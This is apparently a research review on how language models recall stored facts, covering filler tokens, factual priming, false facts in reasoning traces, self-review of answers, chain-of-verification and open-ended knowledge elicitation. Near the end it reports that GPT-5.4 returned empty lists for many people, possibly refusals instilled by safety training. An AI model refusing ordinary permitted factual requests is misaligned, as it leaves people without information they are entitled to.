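Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, come closest to repeating the filler experiment on stored facts. They asked questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", which require one recalled fact and one addition. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on these questions from 54% to about 72%. When the model had to add two recalled numbers, its accuracy rose only from 21% to 24%, while that of Kimi K2, another open model, rose from 27% to 36%. Qwen 3 480B gained nothing on addition. Filler placed before the question didn't help on these tasks, which makes sense because the model can't work on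 a question it hasn't read.

These results support the idea that filler lets a model compute more, but they show less clearly whether it helps with recall. Brauer and colleagues could read the recalled numbers from the model's internal activity at the filler tokens. When DeepSeek V3 gave the wrong sum for two facts, both numbers were still present in that activity, but their sum was not. The model had recalled the facts but failed to add them, so filler may have helped mainly with the addition. Gekhman and colleagues used questions that involve no arithmetic.

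Gekhman and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason may have learned to use their traces as room for computation. That can't be the whole explanation, since neither DeepSeek V3 nor Kimi K2 had reinforcement learning for long reasoning. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) also found that the effect varies with the filler, the task and the model. In one of its multiplication tests, the effect persisted even when the filler tokens couldn't attend to the question, so in that test, at least, filler must have helped in some way other than by giving the model room to work on the problem.

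### Feeding the facts back

Since filler doesn't match real reasoning, the content of the trace must also contribute. Gekhman and colleagues read some traces and found few logical steps. The traces mostly listed candidate answers, planned searches and recalled related facts. This suggested what they call *factual priming*, after the psychological finding that thinking of one concept makes related ones easier to retrieve. To test it, they took the facts out of each trace and gave the model only those:

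1. Gemini-2.5-Pro extracts every self-contained factual statement from the trace.
2. Gemini-2.5-Flash removes statements that only repeat the question.
3. Gemini-2.5-Pro removes statements that reveal the answer, once for the correct answer and once for the answer the model had given.
4. Gemini-2.5-Flash answers the question again, with the remaining facts either in its prompt or in place of its trace.

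A list of facts also adds tokens, so each version has a filler control of similar length. The facts did considerably better than the filler in both versions, and recovered most of the pass@k benefit of reasoning even with reasoning off. With reasoning on, they matched full reasoning on EntityQuestions using far fewer tokens.

Filler recovers most of the improvement in single-answer accuracy, and the facts recover most of the improvement in pass@k. These results are compatible because the two effects can overlap, so their shares needn't add up to 100%. The two metrics also measure different things, since pass@k at large k depends on questions that the model rarely gets right.

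Step 3 removes only statements that link the answer to the question, so the right name can still appear elsewhere in the list and could give the answer away. Gekhman and colleagues therefore tried a stricter filter that removes every fact mentioning the answer. The benefit shrank, but the remaining facts still helped considerably more than filler. Leaked names may explain some of the effect, but they can't explain all of it.

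In a later experiment, *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write such facts. They gave it a question and up to ten triples from related documents, after removing any triple that contained the answer. The model added its own triples, and a second model with fixed weights answered from the combined list. The first model received a reward when the second answered correctly. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose from 50.9% to 59.7% on TriviaQA, close to the 60.1% it reached with ordinary reasoning. On Natural Questions it rose only from 30.8% to 31.3%, compared with 33.8% for reasoning.

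This shows that written facts can carry much of the benefit of reasoning from one model to another, at least on TriviaQA. It is weaker evidence for priming, because the first model could write the answer itself into a triple. The questions were also not fully closed-book, because triples were retrieved.

### Priming or counting?

Gekhman and colleagues' main example of priming is a question about the tenth king of Nepal. Gemini-2.5-Flash correctly answered "Birendra" after listing the kings in its trace. The filter removed the statement about the tenth king. When given the other nine kings with reasoning off, the model still answered "Birendra". When given filler of the same length, it named the seventh king, so the extra tokens alone were not enough to produce the correct answer.

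Gekhman and colleagues describe the nine names as a "semantic warm-up" that makes the tenth easier to recall. But with nine kings listed in order, the counting is already done, and the model may only have to recall who followed the ninth. In that case, the model infers the answer from the list and one more stored fact.

Models can make such an inference without writing anything down. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested three open models with reasoning off on questions that require a chain of facts. When the facts were in the prompt, under invented names, the models got at least 94% right for chains of up to three facts. When they had to recall the facts, they got only 37–64% right for chains of two, even though they knew every fact in the chain. Writing the kings down thus lets a model work mostly from facts in the prompt, which models combine much better than facts they have to recall.

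Shuffling the nine names and removing any numbers could distinguish the two explanations. This should make little difference if the names only prime the model, but the model should do much worse if it uses the list to count. Gekhman and colleagues report no such test, so the example fits either explanation.

Their overall result doesn't depend on this example, because the facts also helped on EntityQuestions, where questions such as whom someone is married to require no counting. The model could still make other short inferences there. For instance, if it recalls the names of a child's parents, it can guess that they are married. But recall is the simpler explanation for most of these questions, and it agrees with the finding by Calderon and colleagues that reasoning mainly recovers facts the model has encoded.

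### False facts in the trace

A model that recalls related facts may get some of them wrong. Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-Flash with web search to check the facts in about 200,000 traces, 100 for each question. They left out traces that contained no facts or contained facts the checker couldn't judge. The table shows how often the remaining traces ended in a correct answer.

| Facts in the trace | SimpleQA Verified (%) | EntityQuestions (%) |
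|---|---|---|
| All true | 41.4 | 71.1 |
| At least one false | 26.4 | 32.2 |

The checker seems reliable, but the evidence is limited. The researchers reviewed 20 of its labels and agreed with all of them, but a checker that is 95% accurate would get all 20 right about a third of the time. The checker was also instructed to call a fact incorrect if it found no supporting evidence, so it may have labeled some true facts about obscure subjects as false.

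The larger problem is that difficult questions may produce both false facts and wrong answers. Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, whether or not the facts in its reasoning are true. We sample 100 traces for each question, and 90 of the easy question's traces contain no false facts, compared with 10 of the hard question's. When the traces are pooled, 82% of those without false facts reach the correct answer, compared with 18% of those with one, even though false facts don't affect accuracy on either question.

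Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared traces for the same question, some with a false fact and others with only true ones. They used questions with at least ten traces of each kind, and left out any that the model always or never got right. For each question, they plotted the model's accuracy after a false fact against its accuracy after only true ones. If false facts made no difference, the points would scatter around a line with a slope of 1. The fitted slopes were 0.84 and 0.86, which they take as evidence of a systematic gap.

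Noise can also produce a slope below 1. With only ten traces, a question that the model gets right half the time can easily come out at 30% or 70%, and such errors on the horizontal axis flatten the fitted line. For example, suppose the true rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 30 points, and every question has exactly ten traces with only true facts. An ordinary regression would then give a slope of about 0.85 even if false facts had no effect. Many questions probably have more traces, which would reduce the problem, but the paper reports no correction for it.

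Even a real gap within questions wouldn't show that false facts cause wrong answers. In some samples, the model may settle on a wrong answer early and then invent facts that fit it. The model may also write more when it is struggling, and a longer trace has more opportunities for a false fact.

To show that a false fact in a trace affects the answer, researchers would have to insert one and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2023. They replaced one sentence of a trace with a mistaken version, let the model continue from there, and compared the new answer with the original. Averaged over different positions of the mistake, roughly 52% of answers changed on algebra problems, 20% on a test of common misconceptions and 7% on easy science questions. Errors in a trace can therefore change the answer, but the model often reaches the same answer anyway.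 The experiment used an older model and multiple-choice questions, so the size of the effect may be different for current models answering closed-book questions.

### Selecting traces with true facts

The audit may be useful even if false facts are only a symptom. Gekhman and colleagues calculated how accurate the model would be if its answers came only from certain traces. This experiment covers 975 and 961 questions because some questions had no suitable traces.

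| Traces kept | SimpleQA Verified (%) | EntityQuestions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9 | 56.9 |
| Those with facts | 30.2 | 58.4 |
| Those with only true facts | 31.3 | 59.8 |

The full improvement is 3.4 points on SimpleQA Verified and 2.9 on EntityQuestions. Each row averages over the same questions, so differences in difficulty cancel out, and noise doesn't bias the result as it does with the slopes. This makes the table better evidence that true facts go with correct answers within a question. It also suggests that the link is modest, since requiring the facts to be true adds only 1.1 and 1.4 points, compared with gaps of 15 and 39 points in the pooled traces. Question difficulty probably accounts for much of the pooled gaps, although the two comparisons are not equivalent because the traces with facts include those whose facts are all true.

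Checking the facts required web search, and anyone with web search can usually look up the answer directly. Gekhman and colleagues suggest using the result in training instead, by rewarding traces whose intermediate facts are true. This should improve the model's answers if false facts lead it to wrong ones, but that hasn't been established. False facts may only be a sign that the model doesn't know the answer, in which case it may learn to write fewer or safer facts and be wrong just as often.

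## Experiments in which the model reviews its own answer

Gekhman and colleagues needed web search to find out which facts in a reasoning trace were false. With reflection, the model has to find its mistakes without outside help. It may replace correct answers as well as wrong ones, so a review improves accuracy only if the model can tell the two apart to some extent.

### Corrected and spoiled answers

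Most experiments use either a three-step protocol (answer, critique, new answer) or a two-step version without the separate critique. In both cases,

accuracy after review = accuracy before + corrected − spoiled

Here "corrected" is the share of all questions that go from wrong to right, and "spoiled" is the share that go from right to wrong. Questions that stay right or stay wrong have no effect.

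Stav and colleagues report both shares for 200 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level academic test. They used the three-step version. Because the first prompt already told the models to think step by step, the results show what a review adds to reasoning, not what it adds to direct prompting.

| Model | Before (%) | Corrected | Spoiled | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
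| Mistral Large | 9.5 | +9.0 | −6.0 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0 | +11.0 | −8.5 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 13.5 | +15.0 | −8.5 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.5 | +15.5 | −8.5 | 23.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2 | +10.6 | −9.3 | 35.4 |

After reviewing its answers, DeepSeek V3.1 improved by 6.5 points, but it changed 17 of its 27 correct answers to wrong ones. It was then right on 37% of the questions it had first answered correctly and 17% of those it had first answered wrongly. The second answer thus depended only weakly on whether the first was correct, so the review looks more like a new attempt than a careful correction.

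Guessing could explain much of the improvement. A blind guess among five options is right 20% of the time, and DeepSeek V3.1 scored exactly 20% after its review. Its first answers scored lower, probably because the test's compilers discarded questions that leading models of the time could answer. The remaining questions tend to have a wrong option that models are likely to choose, so a model that changes its first answer for any reason will tend to score closer to 20%. The sample is also small. Stav and colleagues report DeepSeek's improvement as significant, but 30 answers changed from wrong to right and 17 from right to wrong, which gives a p-value of about 0.04 in a one-sided test and 0.08 in a two-sided one.

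The critique prompt may have added to the losses, because it told the model to identify flaws, errors and incorrect assumptions without mentioning that there might be none. On another test, BIG-Bench Extra Hard, Stav and colleagues told the model not to assume the answer was right or wrong, and to write "No errors found" if it found none.

### Why strong first answers are harder to improve

The effect of a review also depends on how many answers were right to begin with. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, rewrites the identity with two rates:

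change in accuracy = (1 − A) · r − A · h

A review raises accuracy only if r/h is greater than A/(1 − A), where A is the accuracy before the review, r is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, and h is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. If the initial accuracy is 90%, r must be more than nine times h.

Two of Zhang's results show how much the effect of a review depends on the model's starting accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B started at 17% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its review corrected 35% of its wrong answers and made 19% of its right ones wrong, raising its accuracy by 25.5 points. Llama-3.1-70B started at 89% on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions. It also corrected 35% of its wrong answers and made only 5% of its right ones wrong, but its accuracy fell by 1.1 points because it had far more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct.

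The first of these improvements probably has little to do with the model spotting its mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B normally scores above 80% on GSM8K when it reasons step by step, so a starting score of 17% suggests that the first prompt or the answer format lowered the score.

Zhang tested 29 open models, though not every model on every test. A review lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which tests causal inference. By the same formula, a review would lower the accuracy of any model that started above about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam, if it had the rates that DeepSeek V3.1 showed there.

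### Answers that a model can check

Stav and colleagues found a very different pattern on logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists conditions such as "x14 or x19" and asks for an assignment of true or false to every variable that makes all the conditions hold. One of their examples has 19 variables and 40 conditions. It has 524,288 possible assignments, but checking any one takes only 40 simple steps.

On 234 such puzzles, DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy rose from 78.6% to 92.7% after it reviewed its answers. It corrected a wrong answer on 14.5% of the puzzles and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one on 0.4%, which is a single puzzle. None of the five models replaced correct answers with wrong ones on more than 2.1% of the puzzles. A model that checks a correct assignment condition by condition will find nothing wrong, so it has no reason to change it.

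Part of the improvement may come from the review prompt's better instructions. It explained how to check each condition in turn, while the first prompt only asked the model to analyze the formula. A fairer comparison would include the checking procedure in both prompts.

Stav and colleagues also examined whether review helps more when answers are easier to check, using the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Extra Hard. Two language models rated how easy it is to verify an answer to each task without looking anything up. Tasks with higher ratings tended to benefit more from review (rank correlation 0.65). Accuracy rose by 16.2 points on zebra puzzles, where one deduces who lives in which house from a list of clues, but fell by 2.5 points on sports questions and by 4.3 on movie recommendations.

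Most closed-book questions are at the uncheckable end of this scale. Nothing in the question about Nepal's tenth king allows a model to test the name "Jitari Malla". It can only try to recall the answer again, using the same weights that produced the error. Models recognize some answers they can't produce, so a review might reveal that a name is wrong, but the model would still have to recall the right one.

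### Reviews guided by the right answer

The dispute over reflection began in 2023 with reports of large improvements. Huang and colleagues repeated two of these experiments and found that the improvements depended on an answer key, which the original researchers had used to stop the review as soon as the model's answer was correct. Huang and colleagues ran the same tests with and without this rule, for up to two rounds of review. The tests included CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and HotpotQA, a set of closed-book questions that combine several facts.

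| Model | Test | First answer (%) | Review with answer key (%) | Two rounds without it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

When the answer key is used so that only wrong answers are reviewed, the model can't change a correct answer, so its accuracy can only stay the same or rise. On multiple-choice questions, even guessing produces a large improvement. If a model knows that its first choice on a five-option CommonsenseQA question is wrong and tries two of the other four at random, it finds the right one half the time. GPT-3.5 would reach 87.9% by guessing, close to the 89.7% it achieved with its reviews. GPT-4 would reach 91%, which is higher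 than it achieved with its reviews.

Only the HotpotQA rows test closed-book facts, and they cover just 100 questions. GPT-4's drop from 49% to 43% is a net loss of six answers, which could be chance. Huang and colleagues left HotpotQA out of their analysis of changed answers for this reason.

The wording of the prompt probably contributed to GPT-3.5's sharp drop on CommonsenseQA. One prompt that Huang and colleagues took from earlier work told the model to "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some. With a neutral prompt, GPT-4-Turbo lost only one point on CommonsenseQA after two rounds. But Llama-2 fell from 64% to between 36.5% and 43% under three different prompts, including the neutral one, so wording was not the only cause.

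These results conflict less with those of Stav and colleagues than they seem to. Huang and colleagues mostly tested models that already got most of the questions right, so there were more chances to spoil a right answer than to correct a wrong one. Stav and colleagues used newer models on much harder questions and on puzzles whose answers a model can check.

An experiment with small models suggests that explaining a mistake is difficult even when the model is given the right answer. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, gave eight models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights their own wrong reasoning and the correct answer. Each model wrote a hint that wasn't allowed to reveal the answer, then tried the question again with the hint. Accuracy across mathematics, logic and sports questions rose by an average of only 4.4 points. The models retried only questions they had got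 wrong, so accuracy couldn't fall. They also never retried without a hint for comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the hints. Longer hints were associated with smaller improvements, often because they were repetitive or strayed from the problem.

### What a fair test needs

One round of the three-step protocol takes three calls to the model, and the same computation could be used to ask the question three times and take the most common answer. Huang and colleagues made such a comparison for a related method, in which several copies of GPT-3.5 criticize one another's answers to GSM8K problems. With nine responses, this debate scored 83.0% and a majority vote scored 88.2%. A single response scored 76.7%, so the debate would have looked successful if it hadn't been compared with the vote. Stav and colleagues didn't compare reviews with repeated samples. In Inoshita's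 test on nationalities, reflection beat a majority vote over five attempts by only 1.3 points.

A review request should not hint that the answer is wrong. If researchers ask for a review only after an error, the request itself reveals the error. Wording can also suggest an error, even when every answer gets a review. Zhang gave 11 models five review instructions for the same first answers on BoolQ. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it least. Instructions that pushed harder for a change increased the number of correct answers made wrong more than the number of wrong answers corrected.

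Some reviews succeed because the second prompt explains the task better than the first. In one earlier experiment, a model had to write sentences using 20 to 30 given words, and reviews raised its coverage of those words from 44% to 67%. The first prompt hadn't clearly stated that the text must include all the words. When Huang and colleagues added that requirement, the first attempt covered 81.8% of the words, and a review then lowered coverage to 75.1%.

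On multiple-choice and yes/no questions, switching to another option often corrects an error by chance. A test of self-review should therefore compare the model's reviews with random switching, or use questions with many possible answers.

### Adding critiques to several attempts

Li, Yang and Ettinger (2024), in *When Hindsight is Not 20/20*, separated the effect of critiques from that of repeated attempts. They sampled four answers to each question from GPT-3.5 and had it critique every answer independently, so a request for a critique did not indicate that an answer was wrong. The model then saw all four answers with their critiques and gave a final answer. In the control condition, it saw four answers without critiques.

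| Test | Measure | One answer | Four answers | Four answers with critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Word overlap | 57.5 | 57.2 | 60.8 |
| TruthfulQA | Similarity of meaning | 66.8 | 60.7 | 72.8 |
| HotpotQA | Accuracy (%) | 80.3 | 80.8 | 76.2 |

Critiques improved performance on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about matters that people often get wrong, but reduced it on HotpotQA. Two open models, Llama-2 and Mixtral, showed similar patterns.

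Only the TruthfulQA result concerns facts from the model's weights, because Li and colleagues supplied the relevant passages for HotpotQA. The TruthfulQA scores measure whether an answer resembles a true reference answer more than a false one. A critique may raise the score by leading the model to recall that a popular belief is false, which would count as eliciting knowledge. It may also raise the score just by making the answer more cautious, since cautious wording can resemble the true references. We can't tell from the automatic scores which of these happened.

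On HotpotQA, critiques tended to help when most of the four answers were wrong and to hurt when all four were right. Part of this pattern is automatic, since a model given four right answers can do much worse but hardly any better. The difficulty of the question also mattered. A second experiment used ten answers, some made wrong on purpose by altering the passages. Critiques stopped helping once about 20% of the answers were right for easy questions, and about 50% for hard ones.

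*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026), a dissertation by one of the same researchers, has a chapter on what appears to be the same experiment, so it is not independent confirmation.

Li and colleagues recommend asking a model to review its answers only when its first answers are likely to be wrong. To judge this, they suggest checking whether repeated answers agree, because the model's stated confidence was a poor guide. They took 20 questions for which all ten sampled answers were right and 20 for which all ten were wrong, and asked GPT-4 to rate its understanding of each question from −5 to 5. It typically answered 4 or 5 for both groups.

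Zhang trained simple classifiers to select which answers a model should review, with mixed results. On BoolQ, reviewing every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while reviewing only selected answers raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on causal inference, reviewing every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but reviewing only selected answers left it at 56.1%. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the records don't show that every classifier was tested on new questions.

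### Second attempts at an open-ended task

In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) tested reflection on a task with many valid answers. Eight models had to write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short psychological test of trick questions. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. A valid new question needed a tempting wrong answer and only one right answer, and it couldn't copy an existing test question.

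Each model completed eight sessions of four questions. In half the sessions it invented the questions, and in the other half it found existing trick questions to adapt. Three language models graded the results and judged 59 of the 256 questions (23%) valid. The models then reflected on the failed questions and tried to replace them, which raised the average share of valid questions to 44%.

The grading told the models which questions had failed, so this was not reflection in the strict sense. It also protected the valid questions from revision. The improvement of 21 points is about what one would expect from repeated attempts, since the models replaced about 27% of the failed questions with valid ones and had succeeded 23% of the time on the first attempt. Replacements did somewhat worse than first attempts when the models had to invent questions (13% against 17%) but better when they adapted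 existing ones (44% against 29%), so the feedback or the reflection may have helped with adapting.

The experiment also included a plain retry, in which the model answered the failed questions again without first writing itself any advice. This did about as well as retries with self-written keywords or instructions. A self-written explanation of the failure did slightly better overall, but the advantage was not significant in six of the eight models.

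When a replacement failed, it failed in the same way as the original 85% of the time. Because a few kinds of failure were very common, about 75% would have matched even if the failures had been unrelated, so the excess is about 11 points. In one example, OpenAI's o4-mini picked a riddle about lily pads that double in number every day, reasoning that it wasn't part of the test, and made the same choice for the same reason after reflecting. The riddle is one of the test's original questions. Weatherhead and colleagues note that models can list those questions when asked, so o4-mini probably had the relevant fact in its weights but didn't recall it when reflecting.

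### Separate checking questions

A model that rereads its answer tends to repeat the mistakes in it. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, try to avoid this by hiding the answer during the check:

1. The model writes a draft, such as a list of politicians born in New York.
2. It writes questions that would test the draft, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
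3. It answers these questions.
4. It compares the answers with the draft and writes a corrected version.

In the simplest variant, the model does steps 2 and 3 in one go while it can see the draft. In the "two-step" variant, it answers the questions together but can't see the draft. In the "factored" variant, it answers each question in a separate request. In a final variant, the model also compares each answer with the draft, using another request per question, before revising.

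Dhuliawala and colleagues tested these variants on Llama 65B, an open model from 2023. The table shows the best variant for each task. The numbers of correct and false facts in the biographies are calculated from the reported precision and length.

| Task | Precision (%) | Correct items per response | False items per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| People by profession and birthplace | 17 → 36 | 0.59 → 0.38 | 2.95 → 0.68 |
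| Members of Wikipedia categories | 12 → 22 | 0.55 → 0.52 | 4.05 → 1.52 |
| Biographies | 56 → 71 | 9.3 → 8.8 | 7.3 → 3.5 |

The method removed mainly false statements but also some true ones, so the responses became more precise and slightly less complete. Shorter responses alone don't seem to explain the higher precision, at least for biographies. When Dhuliawala and colleagues cut another model's biographies to ten sentences, precision rose only from 41.3% to 42.7%.

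Hiding the draft helped on all the tasks. For biographies, precision was 60.8% when the model could see the draft while checking and 63.7% when it couldn't. The separate comparison step raised it to 71.4%. Open questions also worked better than yes/no questions, which models tend to answer with "yes" whether or not the fact is true.

These results are some of the best evidence that reflection can bring out stored facts. Only about 17% of the people in the first lists belonged there, but the model got about 70% of the individual checking questions right. It often listed people and then, when asked directly, correctly answered that they were born elsewhere. The two percentages measure different things, since it may be easier to recall where a famous politician was born than to think of politicians born in a particular city. This is also why the method works, because it replaces a hard request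 with what is in effect a series of easier, direct questions.

The method also improved results on MultiSpanQA, a closed-book test of 418 questions that each have several short answers, such as who invented the printing press and in what year. Precision rose from 40% to 50% and completeness from 38% to 46%. Completeness can rise because a checking question may bring out a correct answer that replaces a wrong one. Dhuliawala and colleagues didn't compare the method with a majority vote over the same number of requests, so some of the improvement may come from the additional attempts.

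There is still little evidence on how well self-review works for current models on plain closed-book questions. The closest tests are MultiSpanQA, TruthfulQA and the closed-book version of HotpotQA, but the experiments on all three used models from 2023 or early 2024. Humanity's Last Exam has newer results, but its questions mix knowledge with difficult reasoning. None of these results shows how often a current model would correct wrong answers or spoil right ones on a set such as SimpleQA.

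### Reviews inside a reasoning trace

Models trained to reason often review an answer before giving it. A reasoning trace may reach a result, continue with "wait" or "let me check", and reach the same result again. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often such checks change the answer. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. Another language model marked every point where a trace reached a possible answer, and people judged 94% of a sample of these marks correct.

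Over 90% of the checks left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% of the checks corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first possible answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models checked their answers more often on easy problems than on hard ones.

The 2% figure understates how useful the checks are, because a check can only correct a wrong answer, and many first answers were right. The figure also leaves out any mistakes the model noticed before it reached its first answer. Accuracy is a better measure, and it improved slightly because these checks, unlike many of the separate reviews above, corrected more answers than they spoiled.

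Kang and colleagues then trained two models on traces with different numbers of checks, keeping the total amount of text the same. Accuracy was 4.05 points higher after training on traces cut at the sixth possible answer than after training on traces cut at the first. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain, and later corrections for 0.3. Strong reasoning models may therefore gain little from a separate review because they make fewer mistakes on the first try, whether or not they also correct themselves while reasoning.

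All of these problems were mathematical, so a model could check its answer by redoing the calculation. Factual answers offer less to check, so corrections may be even rarer. Zhao and colleagues describe a trace consistent with this, in which gpt-oss-20b became more confident in a wrong award year without any new evidence.

### Effects on diversity

None of these experiments measured diversity by counting the different valid items a model gives over repeated requests, but a few of their results are relevant to it. Chain-of-Verification shortened the lists and removed some correct names, which would reduce diversity unless the remaining names vary more from one request to the next. Li and colleagues found that critiques made GPT-3.5 less likely to choose the most common of its earlier answers, so reviews don't always push a model toward its most typical response.

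Stav and colleagues also had models give one-word clues in the word game Codenames, and Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in 98.7% of reviews. The new clues scored slightly worse on average than the old ones. Frequent changes don't show that the model would produce a wider range of clues overall, because it could replace many different first clues with the same few alternatives.

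## Open-ended requests and recursive crawls

A closed-book question tests one fact chosen in advance, so a set of them covers only what its writers thought to ask. A model's score doesn't reflect any other facts it knows or false claims it would make. Giordano and Razniewski call this *availability bias*, after the psychological term for relying on whatever comes to mind most easily.

Asking a model to describe its own knowledge doesn't solve the problem. Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, asked ChatGPT how many people it knew and got no useful number. They then counted about 1.2 million people in a collection of 100 million triples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

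Researchers have built such collections by prompting a model for all the facts it can give about a subject, and sometimes repeating the prompt for each new subject in its answers. The model's answers determine which facts are collected, but researchers still choose the subjects or the starting point. Simon Razniewski of TU Dresden co-wrote BeQu and all the crawl studies below, so their findings don't independently confirm one another.

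### How BeQu checks an open-ended answer

BeQu asks a model to return all the facts it knows about a subject as triples. The prompt suggests 50 to 100 or more for very popular subjects and 5 or 10 for less popular ones. Giordano and Razniewski then check the answers as follows:

1. They draw random Wikipedia titles and keep those with an article of at least 2,000 characters and at least 10 statements in Wikidata. A language model, Llama 4 Scout, removes titles that are ambiguous or uninformative.
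2. The same model extracts reference triples. It finds about 17 per subject in the Wikipedia article and 94 in snippets from web pages.
3. To measure precision, a search program finds the ten most relevant passages for each triple the tested model wrote. Google's Gemma 4 26B then decides whether the passages support the triple, contradict it or leave it undecided.
4. To measure completeness, Gemma receives one reference triple and the tested model's whole list, and decides whether the list implies the triple.

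For each model, Gemma judges 1,000 triples in each direction, from a sample of 500 subjects that all count equally.

Giordano and Razniewski tested the precision judge on the Wikipedia reference triples, and it accepted 91.5% of them. To create false statements, they then replaced the object of each triple with one from another subject, and the judge accepted only 2.2% of these.

The reference triples from the web are less reliable. The judge accepted only 56.2% of them, partly because the search didn't find the right passage and partly because the triples were noisy or off-topic. They make up about 85% of the reference set, so even a model with full knowledge of a subject probably couldn't reach 100% completeness.

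The reference set also seems to repeat facts. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote an average of 13 triples per subject but matched about 27 reference triples per subject, a quarter of the total. This is probably because web pages about the same subject overlap, so one statement can match several reference triples. If so, completeness gives extra weight to facts that many pages mention.

### What 20 models stated

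Giordano and Razniewski tested 20 models in September and October 2026, though not the newest ones. The table shows seven of them.

| Model | Triples per subject | Precision (%) | Completeness (%) | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45 | 64.0 | 34.9 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20 | 84.4 | 26.4 | 40.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13 | 88.7 | 25.0 | 39.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37 | 55.1 | 24.6 | 34.0 |
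| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 77.4 | 12.4 | 21.3 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 4 | 92.8 | 8.9 | 16.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 16 | 27.6 | 5.6 | 9.3 |

No model reached 35% completeness. Gemini 3 Flash had the best F-score, but more than a third of its statements lacked support, so a reader who cares about reliability would prefer GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5 Nano had the highest precision because it produced very few statements. Larger models generally did better, and among the ten open models, the F-score rose with the logarithm of the number of weights (correlation 0.81).

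Low completeness is poor evidence that a model lacks facts. In a comparison of OpenAI models on 200 subjects, the F-score was 16.5 for GPT-5, 41.7 for GPT-5.1, 23.4 for GPT-5.2 and 44.3 for GPT-5.5. Precision stayed between 75% and 88%, so nearly all of this variation came from completeness. The models are unlikely to have gained, lost and regained that many facts within a few versions. More plausibly, OpenAI changed how readily its models answer such requests. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 had encoded about 95% of the facts they tested.

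Some empty answers may be refusals. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, but for at most 16 of 100 subjects in any other category, such as events or plants. Giordano and Razniewski suggest that safety training may have made it less likely to describe individuals.

### Output schemas and longer lists

Giordano and Razniewski also tried six prompt formats on GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout. The standard BeQu prompt and LMCRAWL let the model choose its own relations. LMCRAWL first asks which relations apply to a subject, then asks about each one separately. The other four formats impose a schema, which is a standard vocabulary for relations. Two use Wikidata's schema, and two use Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for describing web content. Each schema is tried with and without a fixed list of permitted relations.

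The fixed list had the largest effect. With the Schema.org vocabulary, adding the list raised GPT-5.4's precision from 70.9% to 83.9% but lowered its completeness from 22.2% to 11.7%. For DeepSeek V3.2, precision rose from 57.8% to 75.0% and completeness fell from 22.8% to 12.6%.

GPT-5.4 wrote 8 triples per subject with the list and 22 without it. The list contains common relations, which models probably know best and graders can easily confirm, so it mainly excludes the harder statements and doesn't necessarily help models recall facts more accurately. A schema is useful to someone who needs a few reliable facts in a standard form, but it leaves out much of what the model could have stated.

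Asking about each relation separately raised completeness for Llama 4 Scout but not for DeepSeek V3.2. Llama went from 6 triples per subject to 74, and its completeness roughly doubled, from about 6% to 13%, so separate questions can help a model that stops too early. DeepSeek went from 38 triples per subject to 172, but its completeness stayed at about 25% and its precision fell from 57% to 39%. For one subject it wrote 9,247 triples.

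Asking for more triples had similar limits. When Giordano and Razniewski asked DeepSeek for longer lists, its output rose from 38 to 56 triples per subject, but completeness stayed at 27–28% and precision fell from 55.0% to 49.4%.

### Reasoning effort in open-ended requests

Three models answered the standard prompt at three levels of reasoning effort:

| Model | Effort | Triples per subject | Precision (%) | Completeness (%) |
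|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Low | 11.0 | 85.3 | 17.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Medium | 18.6 | 79.7 | 24.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | High | 23.3 | 76.9 | 30.6 |
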